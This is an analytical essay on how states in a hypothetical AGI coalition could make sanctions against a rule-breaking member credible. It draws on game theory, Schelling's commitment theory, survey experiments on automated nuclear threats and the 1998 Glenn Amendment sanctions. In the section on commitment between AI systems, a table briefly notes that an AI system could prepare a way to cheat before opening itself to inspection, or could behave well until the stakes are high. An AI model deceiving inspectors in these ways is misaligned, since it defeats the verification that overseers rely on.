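# Automatic and delegated sanctions as a way to make punishment credible in an AGI coalition

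## Why a threat to punish a defector may not be believed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An AGI coalition is a group of states that jointly develop advanced AI, or jointly limit its development, under agreed rules. No police force enforces these rules, so they hold only while each member expects to do better by keeping them than by breaking them. Members can influence that expectation by threatening rule-breakers with sanctions, such as the loss of trade, technology or voting rights.

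A threat is credible if its target expects the other members to carry it out. Between states this is often doubtful, because sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. Advanced AI makes it more doubtful, because a member that breaks the rules may gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other states together could no longer resist or punish it. The others would therefore have to act early, on incomplete evidence, against a state they may soon have reason to fear.

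Some remedies reduce the punishers' discretion, meaning their freedom to decide after a breach whether to punish. States can approve sanctions before any breach and let them start automatically. They can also delegate the decision to an international body, make threats that leave something to chance, or build enforcement into computer chips and AI agents.

### An invented coalition

Five states sign the Tarn Accord. Arland has the most advanced AI industry and Belmark the second most advanced. Corvia makes the chips both use. Dunmere is the largest customer for Arland's AI services. Estholm, a small state, hosts the coalition's inspectors. Under the Accord, no member may train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power unless the other four approve, and the inspectors may visit any registered data center.

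Arland's government is considering defection, which means breaking the rules to gain an AI advantage. It would fill an unregistered data center with chips and start a training run far over the limit. Its advisers expect the inspectors to discover the site after about four months, and they expect Arland to gain a decisive advantage after about twelve. That leaves the other four members eight months to respond. They have announced that Corvia would stop selling chips to Arland and that all four would close their markets to Arland's AI services.

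### Where things stand in late 2026

No AGI coalition exists, though calls for one increased during 2026. In July, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and that democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, describes that last step as US coordination with China while export controls stay in place. On November 30, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's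 Office, announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and is kept from bad actors. The announcement contains no penalty for a government that ignores them. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news report by Enikos, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and tight timetables among the obstacles.

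As of early December 2026, no agreement in force appears to give anyone the power to punish a state for exceeding a limit on AI development. In September, at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, the United States and China decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Nine governments, including the United States, also agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026). Six companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally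 binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Sanctions against states that exceed a limit have so far only been proposed. For example, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker drawing on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outlines a treaty and names sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible responses to a violation.

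### The defector's choice

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of AI chips with built-in enforcement, offer a small model of Arland's problem. It has two players, which can be two states or two blocs. Each either keeps to the agreement or violates it in secret. Once one side discovers a violation it drops the limits too, and both race. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each player. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, such as a war or the loss of control over an AI system. Three more quantities complete the model:

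- V is the value of winning the race, measured against the 1 for cooperation.
- d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone.
- w is the chance that the side that defects first goes on to win.

A defector collects V only if the race avoids catastrophe and the defector wins it, so defection is worth V(1 − d)w on average. Cooperation holds when

V(1 − d)w < 1.

If V = 2, d = 0.1 and w = 0.7 for Arland, defection is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26. This is more than 1, so Arland defects.

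These numbers are less favorable to cooperation than the ones Aarne and Petrie prefer. They assume V is at most 1.5, a compromise between the values for states that value extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount (V from 2 to 10) and states that care little for anything beyond what they already hold (V near 1). They assume d is at least 0.1, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers put at least a 5% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. With V = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cooperation holds as long as w stays below 0.74, so a state would need odds of roughly three to one before defection was worthwhile. At V = 2, w must stay below 0.56. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result depends heavily on V, and nobody has a good way to measure V.

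The only punishment in this model is that the other side races as well. That response is easy to believe, since Belmark would hardly sit still while Arland pulled ahead, but w already takes it into account. To represent sanctions the inequality needs another term. Let S be the loss that the sanctions inflict on the defector, and q the chance, as the defector sees it, that the others carry them out. Cooperation then holds when

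V(1 − d)w − qS < 1.

Suppose Arland would lose S = 0.5 if the others closed their markets to it. The expected loss from sanctions has to exceed the 0.26 by which defection beats cooperation, so q must exceed 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52, which means Arland has to think it slightly more likely than not that the others will impose the sanctions. The formula also assumes that Arland suffers the loss whether or not it wins. That is reasonable for a penalty that takes effect within the eight months, but much less so for one that comes after Arland has become too strong to punish.

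Sanctions can also deter defection by lowering the defector's chance of winning the race. If Corvia's chip cutoff reduced Arland's chance of winning, w, from 0.7 to 0.55, defection would be worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.99, and Arland would narrowly prefer to stay in the Accord even if the cutoff did it no other harm. But if the cutoff only lowers w, Arland has to be about 96% sure it will happen before staying is the better choice. If the sanctions also make Arland lose 0.5 in trade, a q of about 0.34 is enough. Faster detection also lowers w. Aarne and Petrie expect w to stay near 0.5 when the other side notices a violation quickly, which would make defection worth 0.9 to Arland even before anyone imposes a sanction.

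If the danger is high enough, nobody defects, however good the odds of winning. Suppose Arland is certain to win, so that w = 1. Defection is then worth V(1 − d), which is less than 1 exactly when d is greater than 1 − 1/V. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/V, which does not follow from their own inequality. The error is easy to miss because both formulas give 0.5 at V = 2. At V = 1.5 the printed formula gives 0.67 and the correct one gives 0.33. The error is harmless there because, when d is between those two values, their other condition only requires w to be below some number greater than 1, which it always is. Above V = 2 the error matters. At V = 4 the printed rule would count an agreement as safe once d passed 0.25, but the correct threshold is 0.75, and at d = 0.3 a sure winner would get 2.8 by defecting. Their ceiling of 0.74 on w comes from the other condition and is still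 correct.

The model probably makes cooperation look somewhat easier than it is, because it treats domination by a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that real states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing to a rival is worth 0.2 instead of 0, a failed defection is less bad for the defector. Arland's payoff from defecting then rises to about 1.31, and with S = 0.5 the q needed to deter Arland rises from 0.52 to 0.63.

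### The punisher's choice

The value of q depends on what the other members will want to do after a breach, although so far we have treated it as a number that could be set freely.

Four months in, the inspectors find the data center, and Corvia's government has to decide whether to stop the chip sales. Call the cost of punishing c and the benefit b. Corvia benefits because the cutoff makes Arland more likely to lose the race. The benefit cannot include deterring this breach, which Arland has already committed, and Corvia gains nothing directly from Arland's loss of 0.5. If the four loyal members acted as a single player, the race would be worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.54 to them without the cutoff and 2 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.81 with it, a gain of 0.27. If the four states share that gain equally, b is about 0.07 for each.

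Now let c be 0.10 for Corvia. Imposing the sanctions would bring the four a combined gain of 0.27, but Corvia would give up 0.10 to get 0.07, so a Corvian government that is free to choose does nothing. Arland's advisers can work this out before the breach. They set q to zero, the sanctions drop out of the inequality, and defection is worth 1.26 again. Had Arland been sure of the whole package, defection would have been worth 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. Arland would have kept to the rules, and Corvia would never have had to give up the 0.10. But Corvia decides whether to act only after the breach, when it is too late for Arland's belief to prevent it.

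Several things raise c. The most obvious is lost trade: Corvia loses its best customer, and Dunmere loses AI services its firms rely on. Arland can also retaliate with sanctions of its own or with cyberattacks, and it has the strongest AI systems to do it with. The punishers also risk revenge later if Arland wins the race. Even after a cutoff, the chance that Arland wins without a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.55, or about one half, and it would know which government had led the embargo. If it would then inflict a loss of 0.1 on Corvia, the expected loss from revenge is about 0.05. Suppose this is half of Corvia's c, and lost sales and immediate retaliation are the other half. Without the fear of revenge, c would be 0.05, less than b, and Corvia would punish. Finally, Corvia and Dunmere might each wait for the other to close its market first, hoping the other will bear the losses.

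Delay gives the members less reason to punish Arland. Every month Arland trains more models and stockpiles more chips, so a cutoff lowers its chance of winning by less and b shrinks. Revenge also looks more likely, so c grows. The threat is therefore weakest against a defector that has already built up its models and chips, which is the one the members most need to stop.

In ordinary diplomacy, a state often punishes at a loss to deter future violators. The value of that deterrence is part of b, and it can be large between trading partners who will deal with each other for decades. In the Tarn Accord, it counts only if there could be later violations to deter. If Arland gained a decisive advantage, Corvia's reputation for firmness would be worth very little.

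Arland cannot know c and b exactly, and governments change. Its advisers might estimate a 30% chance that the Corvian government will be willing to bear the cost. With the full package, defection would then be worth about 1.03, still just above 1. The members could threaten harsher sanctions to make up for the doubt, but these usually cost more to impose, which lowers q. Once q is zero, no value of S is large enough to deter defection.

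### Whether fear of the race is enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement. Those who want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task, assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack data centers and chip plants to stop it. A system able to overwhelm great powers would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would give a handful of people enormous power over their own country. No state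 would therefore want to race if it trusted the others to hold back.

They call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustrative table, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This reads the column player's payoff first in each cell, the only order that fits their text.) Racing is the better choice only for a state that expects the other to race. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They suggest that the prospect of conflict may be "enforcement enough."

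Aarne and Petrie describe the same kind of game, which they call a stag hunt, for every case in which their inequality holds. The disagreement is over the numbers. Divide the payoffs in the table by 10 and a lone defector gets 0.2, where Arland gets 1.26. With V = 2 and w = 0.7, defection is worth as little as 0.2 only if the risk of catastrophe is about 86%. The argument does not need a figure that extreme, because without any sanctions cooperation holds whenever V(1 − d)w is below 1. How much risk that takes depends on how much the defector wants to win:

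| Value of winning (V) | Risk of catastrophe needed if w = 0.7 | Risk of catastrophe needed if the defector is sure to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

For states that want little beyond their own survival, V is close to 1, and Katzke and Futerman's argument holds at almost any level of risk. It fails for Arland, which values winning at 2 and puts the risk at 0.1. Arland's choice depends on the risk its leaders believe in. A government persuaded that its engineers have the technology under control will act on a low estimate of d even if the true risk is high.

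Even a state that cares only about survival may race to build superintelligence if it does not trust other states to hold back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence, and believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. The United States builds because it sees a 10% risk of disaster from building and a 20% risk from holding back. Shared fear of disaster keeps states out of the race only once they have good reason to think that the others are staying out too.

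Like any other threat of punishment, the threat of conflict is credible only if someone would want to attack the data center after the breach. This is fairly plausible between two great powers, because the one that attacks keeps the whole benefit (0.27 in the example), although the harm from a war could easily exceed that. In a coalition of five, each member would rather leave the attack to someone else.

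Katzke and Futerman also write that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake, a doubt that applies to every form of automatic or delegated sanction. This seems right for a state that expects to perish if it complies, because no embargo will deter it. Arland, however, expects to survive and do well inside the Accord and somewhat better outside it, so a penalty it believed in would have to take away only the difference of 0.26.

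## Making a threat credible by giving up the choice

Corvia's threat fails because carrying it out would leave Corvia worse off. Corvia could solve this by arranging beforehand that it either can't ignore a breach or would suffer badly for ignoring one. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory of such arrangements around 1960, largely with nuclear deterrence in mind.

### What a commitment is

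Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, introduced the idea with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but just saying he will go no higher won't persuade the seller. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his claim that he will go no higher than $16,000 has become true. A seller who can see the bet, and who would still gain by selling at $16,000, accepts.

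A commitment in this sense is a visible and irreversible change in one's own incentives or options, made to change what someone else expects. The penalty for backing down only has to exceed the gain from backing down, which for Corvia is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. If Corvia posted a bond worth 0.05 that it would lose by shipping chips after the inspectors reported a breach, it would stop the shipments.

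Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that some options are a liability, although governments usually prefer to keep their options open. He thought American promises to defend distant allies were believable only because the United States had given up choices that it might have found too attractive in an emergency. In his view, deterrence usually failed because an adversary thought it saw an option that Washington had neglected to close off.

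### Warnings, bluffs and promises

Schelling called a statement a threat only if the speaker would prefer not to carry it out when the time came, and a warning if the speaker would want to do it anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. Belmark's statement that it would race if Arland did is a warning and needs no commitment behind it, whereas Corvia's statement about chip sales is a threat.

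A bluffer does not intend to carry out the threat and hopes the target will misjudge the bluffer's costs or temper. But a sincere threat can be just as empty, since governments have meant their threats and then changed their minds when the time came to act.

A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other side welcomes. Schelling found it hard to draw the line between threats and promises because many threats work only with a promise attached. To get conspirators to come forward, the police must promise immunity to those who confess as well as threaten a relentless search. Similarly, the Accord's sanctions deter Arland only if Arland trusts the others to keep buying its AI services while it complies. If they might close their markets anyway, Arland gains little by complying.

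Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the punisher more than the target. A driver can threaten to ram an old car with a new one, and if the other driver believes it, it doesn't matter that the new car would cost more to repair. Similarly, Dunmere relies on Arland's AI services and might lose more than Arland by closing its market, but its threat to do so could still help deter Arland.

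### The discarded steering wheel

Game theorists often illustrate commitment with the game of chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other, and a driver who swerves alone loses face. Say that this costs him 1 and gives the other driver 1, that both get 0 if both swerve, and that a crash costs each of them 10. Neither can win simply by announcing that he will go straight, because he would rather lose 1 than 10 and the other driver knows it. But if he throws his steering wheel out of the window in plain view, he can no longer swerve. The other driver now has to choose between losing 1 and losing 10, so he swerves. (If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.)

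In a game of chicken, a driver without a steering wheel goes straight whatever the other driver does, whereas an automatic sanction takes effect only if the target breaks the rules. Both use a principle that Schelling took from accident law, the "last clear chance". Up to some point either party can prevent a collision, and after that perhaps only one of them can. By making its reaction automatic, a punisher leaves that last chance to the target. The target also needs a way to back down. Schelling noted that the Greek commander Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter an attack, but left his enemies a way to retreat when he attacked.

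### Why governments abandon good plans

Corvia's difficulty is an example of what economists call time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce stops being the best plan to carry out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard analysis in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it wants people to believe that it will never pay for dams there. But once the houses are built, building the dams is the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

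A no-dams policy is valuable because it influences where people build. Once they have built, it no longer can, so a government that reconsiders the policy counts only the remaining costs and benefits. Corvia is in the same position after a breach. If each of the four loyal members gets a quarter of their joint payoff, Corvia gets 0.25 while the Accord holds. After a breach, it gets about 0.14 if it does nothing and 0.10 if it stops the chip sales.

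Before a breach, Corvia wants Arland to believe in the cutoff, because Corvia gets 0.25 if Arland stays in the Accord and 0.14 if Arland defects. If Arland would otherwise defect, Corvia risks about 0.03 by binding itself, for a possible gain of 0.11. The commitment is worthwhile for Corvia even if its chance of keeping Arland in the Accord is only a little over one in five.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules and make those rules slow to change. For example, they suggested that Congress could pass economic policy rules that would take effect only after two years.

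### What automatic sanctions have to achieve

The case for automatic sanctions applies this reasoning to a coalition. It rests on five conditions:

1. The punisher has bound itself, so that failing to punish is impossible or costs more than punishing.
2. The target knows this.
3. The target did not bind itself first.
4. The commitment lasts longer than the temptation to undo it.
5. The punisher can still inflict the harm when the time comes.

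If all of these hold and the harm outweighs what the target would gain by defecting, a target that understands its own interests complies, and the sanction never takes effect.

A government that wants to bind itself must leave itself no loopholes. Schelling observed that once a breach has happened, both sides want to avoid the punishment, so they will cooperate to find reasons why the threat does not apply. He therefore advised attaching threats to visible acts instead of intentions, even if the rule is then somewhat arbitrary, as when a law penalizes carrying a weapon instead of using it. For the Accord, "operating an unregistered data center above a stated size" would be a much better trigger than "seeking a decisive advantage", because governments could debate for months whether the latter had occurred.

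The penalty has to be just as easy to observe. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for Western Europe, said it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not yet set the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Corvia would avoid this problem by pledging to ship no chips at all rather than to "reduce" exports.

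Schelling also recommended dividing a large threat into small ones where possible. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid over one misused grant is hard to believe. If the donor instead threatens to cut the aid a little after each misuse, it can carry out the first few cuts and so make the later ones believable. Dividing the threat would help against a member that exceeded the computing limit in small steps, but would do less against Arland, which plans a single large breach.

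### Whether the target can see the commitment

A commitment cannot deter a target that does not know about it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation but told outsiders little about it, as Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*.

*Commitment and Observability in Games* (Kyle Bagwell, 1995) shows that a commitment can lose all its value if the other side observes it with even a little error. Suppose the Accord's four loyal members bind themselves either all together or not at all. Binding themselves lowers each member's payoff by 0.01 through lost flexibility, and Arland's intelligence service reports correctly 99% of the time whether they have done it. If everyone is sure that the members will bind themselves, Arland's advisers will attribute any report that they have not to the 1% error, and Arland will comply anyway. But then each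 member would gain 0.01 if they did not bind themselves, so they would not do it. The only outcome that everyone can correctly be sure of is that the members do not bind themselves and Arland defects.

This holds however small the error is, but only if neither side randomizes its moves. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1997 that when the error is small, there is also an equilibrium with some randomness in which commitment keeps nearly all its value. In the example, the members bind themselves about 98% of the time, and Arland defects about 9% of the time when its intelligence service reports that they haven't bound themselves. The occasional defection makes binding worthwhile for the members, and their occasional failure to bind gives Arland a reason to take the reports seriously. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller later had people play a version of Bagwell's game in a laboratory and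 found no support for his prediction among experienced players. A clearly worded, published law should therefore keep most of its deterrent value even if foreign analysts sometimes misread it.

Secret agreements are probably the greater danger. Michael Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) examines them in cases where people hire an agent to act for them. Someone might publicly hire a stubborn negotiator and pay him only for refusing to give way. If the two can secretly replace that contract, a rational opponent will disregard it and expect whatever terms suit the employer best, so in the simplest case hiring the negotiator doesn't change the outcome.

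Schelling had seen a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third person to cancel it. Suppose Estholm holds Corvia's bond. Corvia would pay at most 0.03 for a secret release, and Estholm would refuse because it would lose its own 0.07 share of the benefit from the cutoff. But Arland could offer far more than 0.07, since escaping the cutoff is worth 0.27 to it. Schelling proposed making the bet with many people, so that reaching them all would be too expensive. For the Accord, that would mean giving several governments a claim on the bond and requiring all of them to agree in public before Corvia got it back.

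### Whether the commitment comes early enough and lasts long enough

According to Schelling, the target's best defense is to act before anyone makes the threat or, failing that, to commit itself irrevocably to acting. If Arland has already filled its data center and promised its voters the results, a new sanctions rule will only ensure that everyone suffers. The members would do better to adopt the rule when they form the coalition, before any of them has invested much in a breach. Even an early rule might not stop a breach that the government does not control, such as a training run that Arland's leading AI company starts without the government's knowledge.

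Legislatures can repeal what they have enacted, but repeal matters only if it is quick compared with the defector's bid for a decisive advantage. If we ignore the chip cutoff and assume that Arland loses 0.5 from the closing of the markets, spread evenly over the eight months that the members have to respond, then after a little more than four months its loss exceeds the 0.26 it gains by defecting. If repeal takes longer than that, the prospect of repeal doesn't make defection worthwhile. If a parliament could lift the sanctions within six weeks, Arland would lose only about 0.09. With a two-year delay like the one Kydland and Prescott suggested, the race would be over before the repeal took effect.

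Schelling gave the example of American negotiators whose position Congress has fixed by law. If Congress will not meet again in time to change the law, foreign negotiators know that pressing them is useless. But a government can stop enforcing a law immediately, without repealing it. If Corvia quietly tells its customs officers not to enforce the sanctions, it makes no difference how long repeal would take.

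### Will and capacity

To explain what makes a threat work, Schelling quoted a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks the streets of London with explosives in his coat and a detonator in his hand. The chemist explains that the police leave him alone because they believe he would use the explosives, and that carrying them would not protect him without that belief.

Corvia has the means to punish but lacks the will. An automatic rule can make up for this by raising q, the chance that the sanctions happen, to 1 in the inequality, but it doesn't change how much they hurt. Suppose Arland has stockpiled enough chips for the whole training run. The cutoff then doesn't affect its chance of winning, but losing 0.5 in trade still reduces the value of defection to 0.76, so Arland complies. If it has also found other customers for its AI services and would lose only 0.25, defection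 is worth 1.01, and Arland defects even though it is certain that the sanctions will come. The rule is useless once Arland has a decisive advantage, because the sanctions then do it no real harm.

The members therefore have to preserve their ability to punish, whatever rule they adopt for using it. Corvia could deliver chips monthly and refuse to sell a member more than it needs for its registered data centers. Arland would then still depend on Corvia's deliveries when the sanction took effect.

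### Commitment between AI systems

States have a limited set of ways to bind themselves. Leskelä asks whether advanced AI systems could do better in a world where several of them compete and no authority stands above them. The concern there is with AI systems bargaining among themselves, but governments might come to rely on such systems to negotiate or enforce agreements. The survey covers six broad approaches, each with a serious weakness:

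| Approach | How it could make a commitment believable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | AI systems inspect each other's code, or let a trusted third party do so | Large trained models are hard to interpret, and a system could prepare a way to cheat before opening itself to inspection |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system examines the others' intentions | It must stay well ahead of the systems it examines, at great expense |
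| Network of trust | Two systems that distrust each other deal through a third that both trust | It depends on ties that happen to exist because of shared designs or history |
| Automatic mechanism | A simple device reacts to events in a predictable way | It is inflexible, and a clever builder may have found a way around it |
| Strategic delegation | An agent with different goals acts for its principal | The agent's goals may be as hard to verify as the principal's |
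| Repeated dealings | Breaking a commitment costs future trade or brings punishment | A system can behave well until the stakes are high enough |

The arbitrator could need a very large lead. Researchers still cannot explain most of what a tiny worm does with its 302 neurons, and human brains have billions. Repeated dealings, like Corvia's reputation for firmness, are worth little if the winner can eliminate the others.

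Leskelä also concludes that threats are generally harder to make believable than offers of cooperation. Verifying a threatener's intentions often requires the target's help, and the target has little reason to give it. Simple automatic mechanisms are an exception, because the target can understand them with little effort. They suit destructive threats but cannot easily represent a complicated agreement.

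A coalition can more easily make its threats credible than an extortionist can, because its members agree to the sanctions before anyone knows who will break the rules. When Arland joins, it has a reason to help verify that the sanctions against Belmark would take effect, and the same checks show that the sanctions against Arland would too. Arland has no such reason if it already intends to defect.

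### Experiments with automated nuclear threats

Few researchers have tested whether people find an automatic threat more believable than one that leaves the decision to a person. In the most direct test, *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran three survey experiments in Britain about nuclear threats. They reasoned that a computer would not take into account how harmful or irrational a nuclear strike would be unless programmed to, so a leader's threat should be more believable if a computer makes the decision. They acknowledged that people would still have to build the system, switch it on and leave any override unused.

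The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to defend. All respondents first read an ambiguous threat. Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and adds that Russia's radar and satellites could detect such an attack. He does not mention using nuclear weapons.

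Respondents then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries immediately at the first sign of either action. In the human-decided version, Putin will make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin announces that Russia's AI systems will launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. A computer will make the final decision "rather than Putin", and the intelligence agencies confirm that the order has been given and that the system is on.

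The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public, about 400 for each explicit version. After the ambiguous threat, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56% did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. On average, respondents who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-decided one, and the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake more than 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20%, compared with 10.9%).

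Telling people outright that a computer would make the final decision may have contributed to this result. For the second experiment, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would decide and surveyed about 1,060 members of the public. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but this difference was not statistically significant.

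The third experiment used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Each read both explicit versions in random order.

| Average answer of the Members of Parliament | Ambiguous threat | Human-decided nuclear threat | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
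| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians found the automated threat hardly more credible than the human-decided one, and neither the difference in credibility nor the difference in accident risk was statistically significant. Yet automation made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure how a computer would behave, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. They call their evidence that automation helps "somewhat inconsistent".

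Whether automation would deter Arland depends on which group its decision-makers resemble. If Arland's advisers put the chance of the full package at 30%, defection is worth about 1.03. If automation raised that estimate by 12.3 points, as in the first public sample, defection would be worth 0.93 and Arland would comply. A rise of about half a point, as among the politicians, would leave it at 1.02, and Arland would defect. Members of Parliament are much closer to the people who would advise a government, although the sample of 117 was small. All three experiments also recorded only what people said about an imaginary crisis.

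Nuclear threats differ from trade sanctions in two ways that could affect how useful automation is. A nuclear strike on another nuclear power might be suicidal, so automation has a great deal of doubt to remove. Stopping chip sales is merely expensive, so a target may find that threat fairly believable even without automation. An automatic sanction also usually depends on officials and companies to carry it out, whereas the computer in the scenario launches the weapon itself.

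The scenario also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, so they did not have to ask whether the commitment was real. That doubt would be central for a coalition. Respondents also had to judge only a single act, which nobody could take back. Sanctions harm the punishers every month, and each month the four governments could look for a way to lift them. Arland's advisers would have to estimate how likely the members were to keep the sanctions in place for all eight months.

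## Sanctions written into national law before a breach

A parliament can approve a package of sanctions before anyone has broken the rules. This pre-authorized package saves the weeks that officials would otherwise spend drafting orders and collecting votes while the defector trains its models. But it adds little credibility unless the law also limits what the government may decide later.

Such a law can settle three separate matters in advance:

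1. The penalties, such as which exports stop and which accounts banks must freeze.
2. The finding of a breach, meaning who decides that one has occurred and on what evidence.
3. The duty to act, meaning whether the government must impose the penalties after the finding or merely may.

A law can fix the penalties but leave open whether a breach has occurred and whether the penalties must follow. Suppose Corvia's parliament lists every chip that Corvia would stop selling to a member that breaks the Accord, and allows the trade minister to stop the sales "if appropriate". The minister still weighs a loss of 0.10 from stopping sales against a gain of 0.07, and keeps selling. If the law instead requires the minister to stop sales after finding a breach, a reluctant minister can avoid finding one.

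### The Glenn Amendment

The US Congress came close to settling all three matters in the Glenn Amendment, which bears the name of Senator John Glenn. Congress passed the current version in 1994, replacing a law that dated from 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* sets out how it works. If the president determines that a country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 has now detonated one, the president "shall forthwith impose" seven sanctions:

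- an end to most foreign aid
- an end to arms sales
- an end to military financing
- an end to US government credit and guarantees
- a ban on loans from US banks to the country's government
- a ban on exports of certain sensitive goods
- US opposition to loans from international lenders such as the World Bank

The president could delay the sanctions once, for up to 30 days of congressional session, but could not waive them. The law had no procedure for ending the sanctions, so lifting them would take another act of Congress.

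Congress gave Reagan no waiver in the 1981 version because of a specific concern about Pakistan, not because of Schelling's theory. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) quotes Leonard Weiss, a senior aide to Glenn, on this concern. Congress feared that the Reagan administration would overlook a Pakistani test because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

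India tested nuclear devices on May 11 and 13, 1998, and announced the tests itself. President Clinton made the required determination on May 13. Pakistan tested on May 28 and 30, and Clinton made the same determination on May 30. He did not use the 30-day delay in either case. The sanctions therefore began within two days of each country's first test, as the law's drafters wanted.

Officials still had considerable freedom in carrying out the sanctions. Nobody had used the law before and no regulations existed, so the administration did not announce the details until June 18. The Congressional Research Service (1998) recorded that banks pleaded with the Treasury to be careful, because a lending ban might endanger their branches in the two countries. The Treasury eventually found a reading of the law that exempted US banks, according to Morrow and Carriere. The law also required the government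 to "oppose" international loans, but in July officials said they would only abstain when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) voted on a loan to Pakistan, and they considered this compliance.

### How Congress undid its own law

The Glenn Amendment required the president to impose sanctions, but Congress could still pass exemptions. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat, and it planned to hold a wheat auction in mid-July. American farmers could not take part without government export credit, which the sanctions blocked. On July 9 the Senate voted 98–0 to exempt farm credit. Clinton signed the exemption on July 14, the day before bidding closed, and the American farmers won the contract.

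The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* describes what followed. Glenn had threatened to filibuster the farm bill, which forced its supporters to drop a broader waiver. But a few days later, while Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight, Senator Sam Brownback offered a similar waiver and the Senate adopted it. Business groups and a growing Indian-American community also lobbied for relief. By October 1999 Congress had allowed the president to waive all the sanctions indefinitely.

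| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 13 and 30, 1998 | Clinton imposes sanctions on India, then on Pakistan |
| July 14, 1998 | Farm credit becomes exempt |
| October 21, 1998 | Congress lets the president waive most economic sanctions for a year |
| December 1, 1998 | Clinton formally uses that power |
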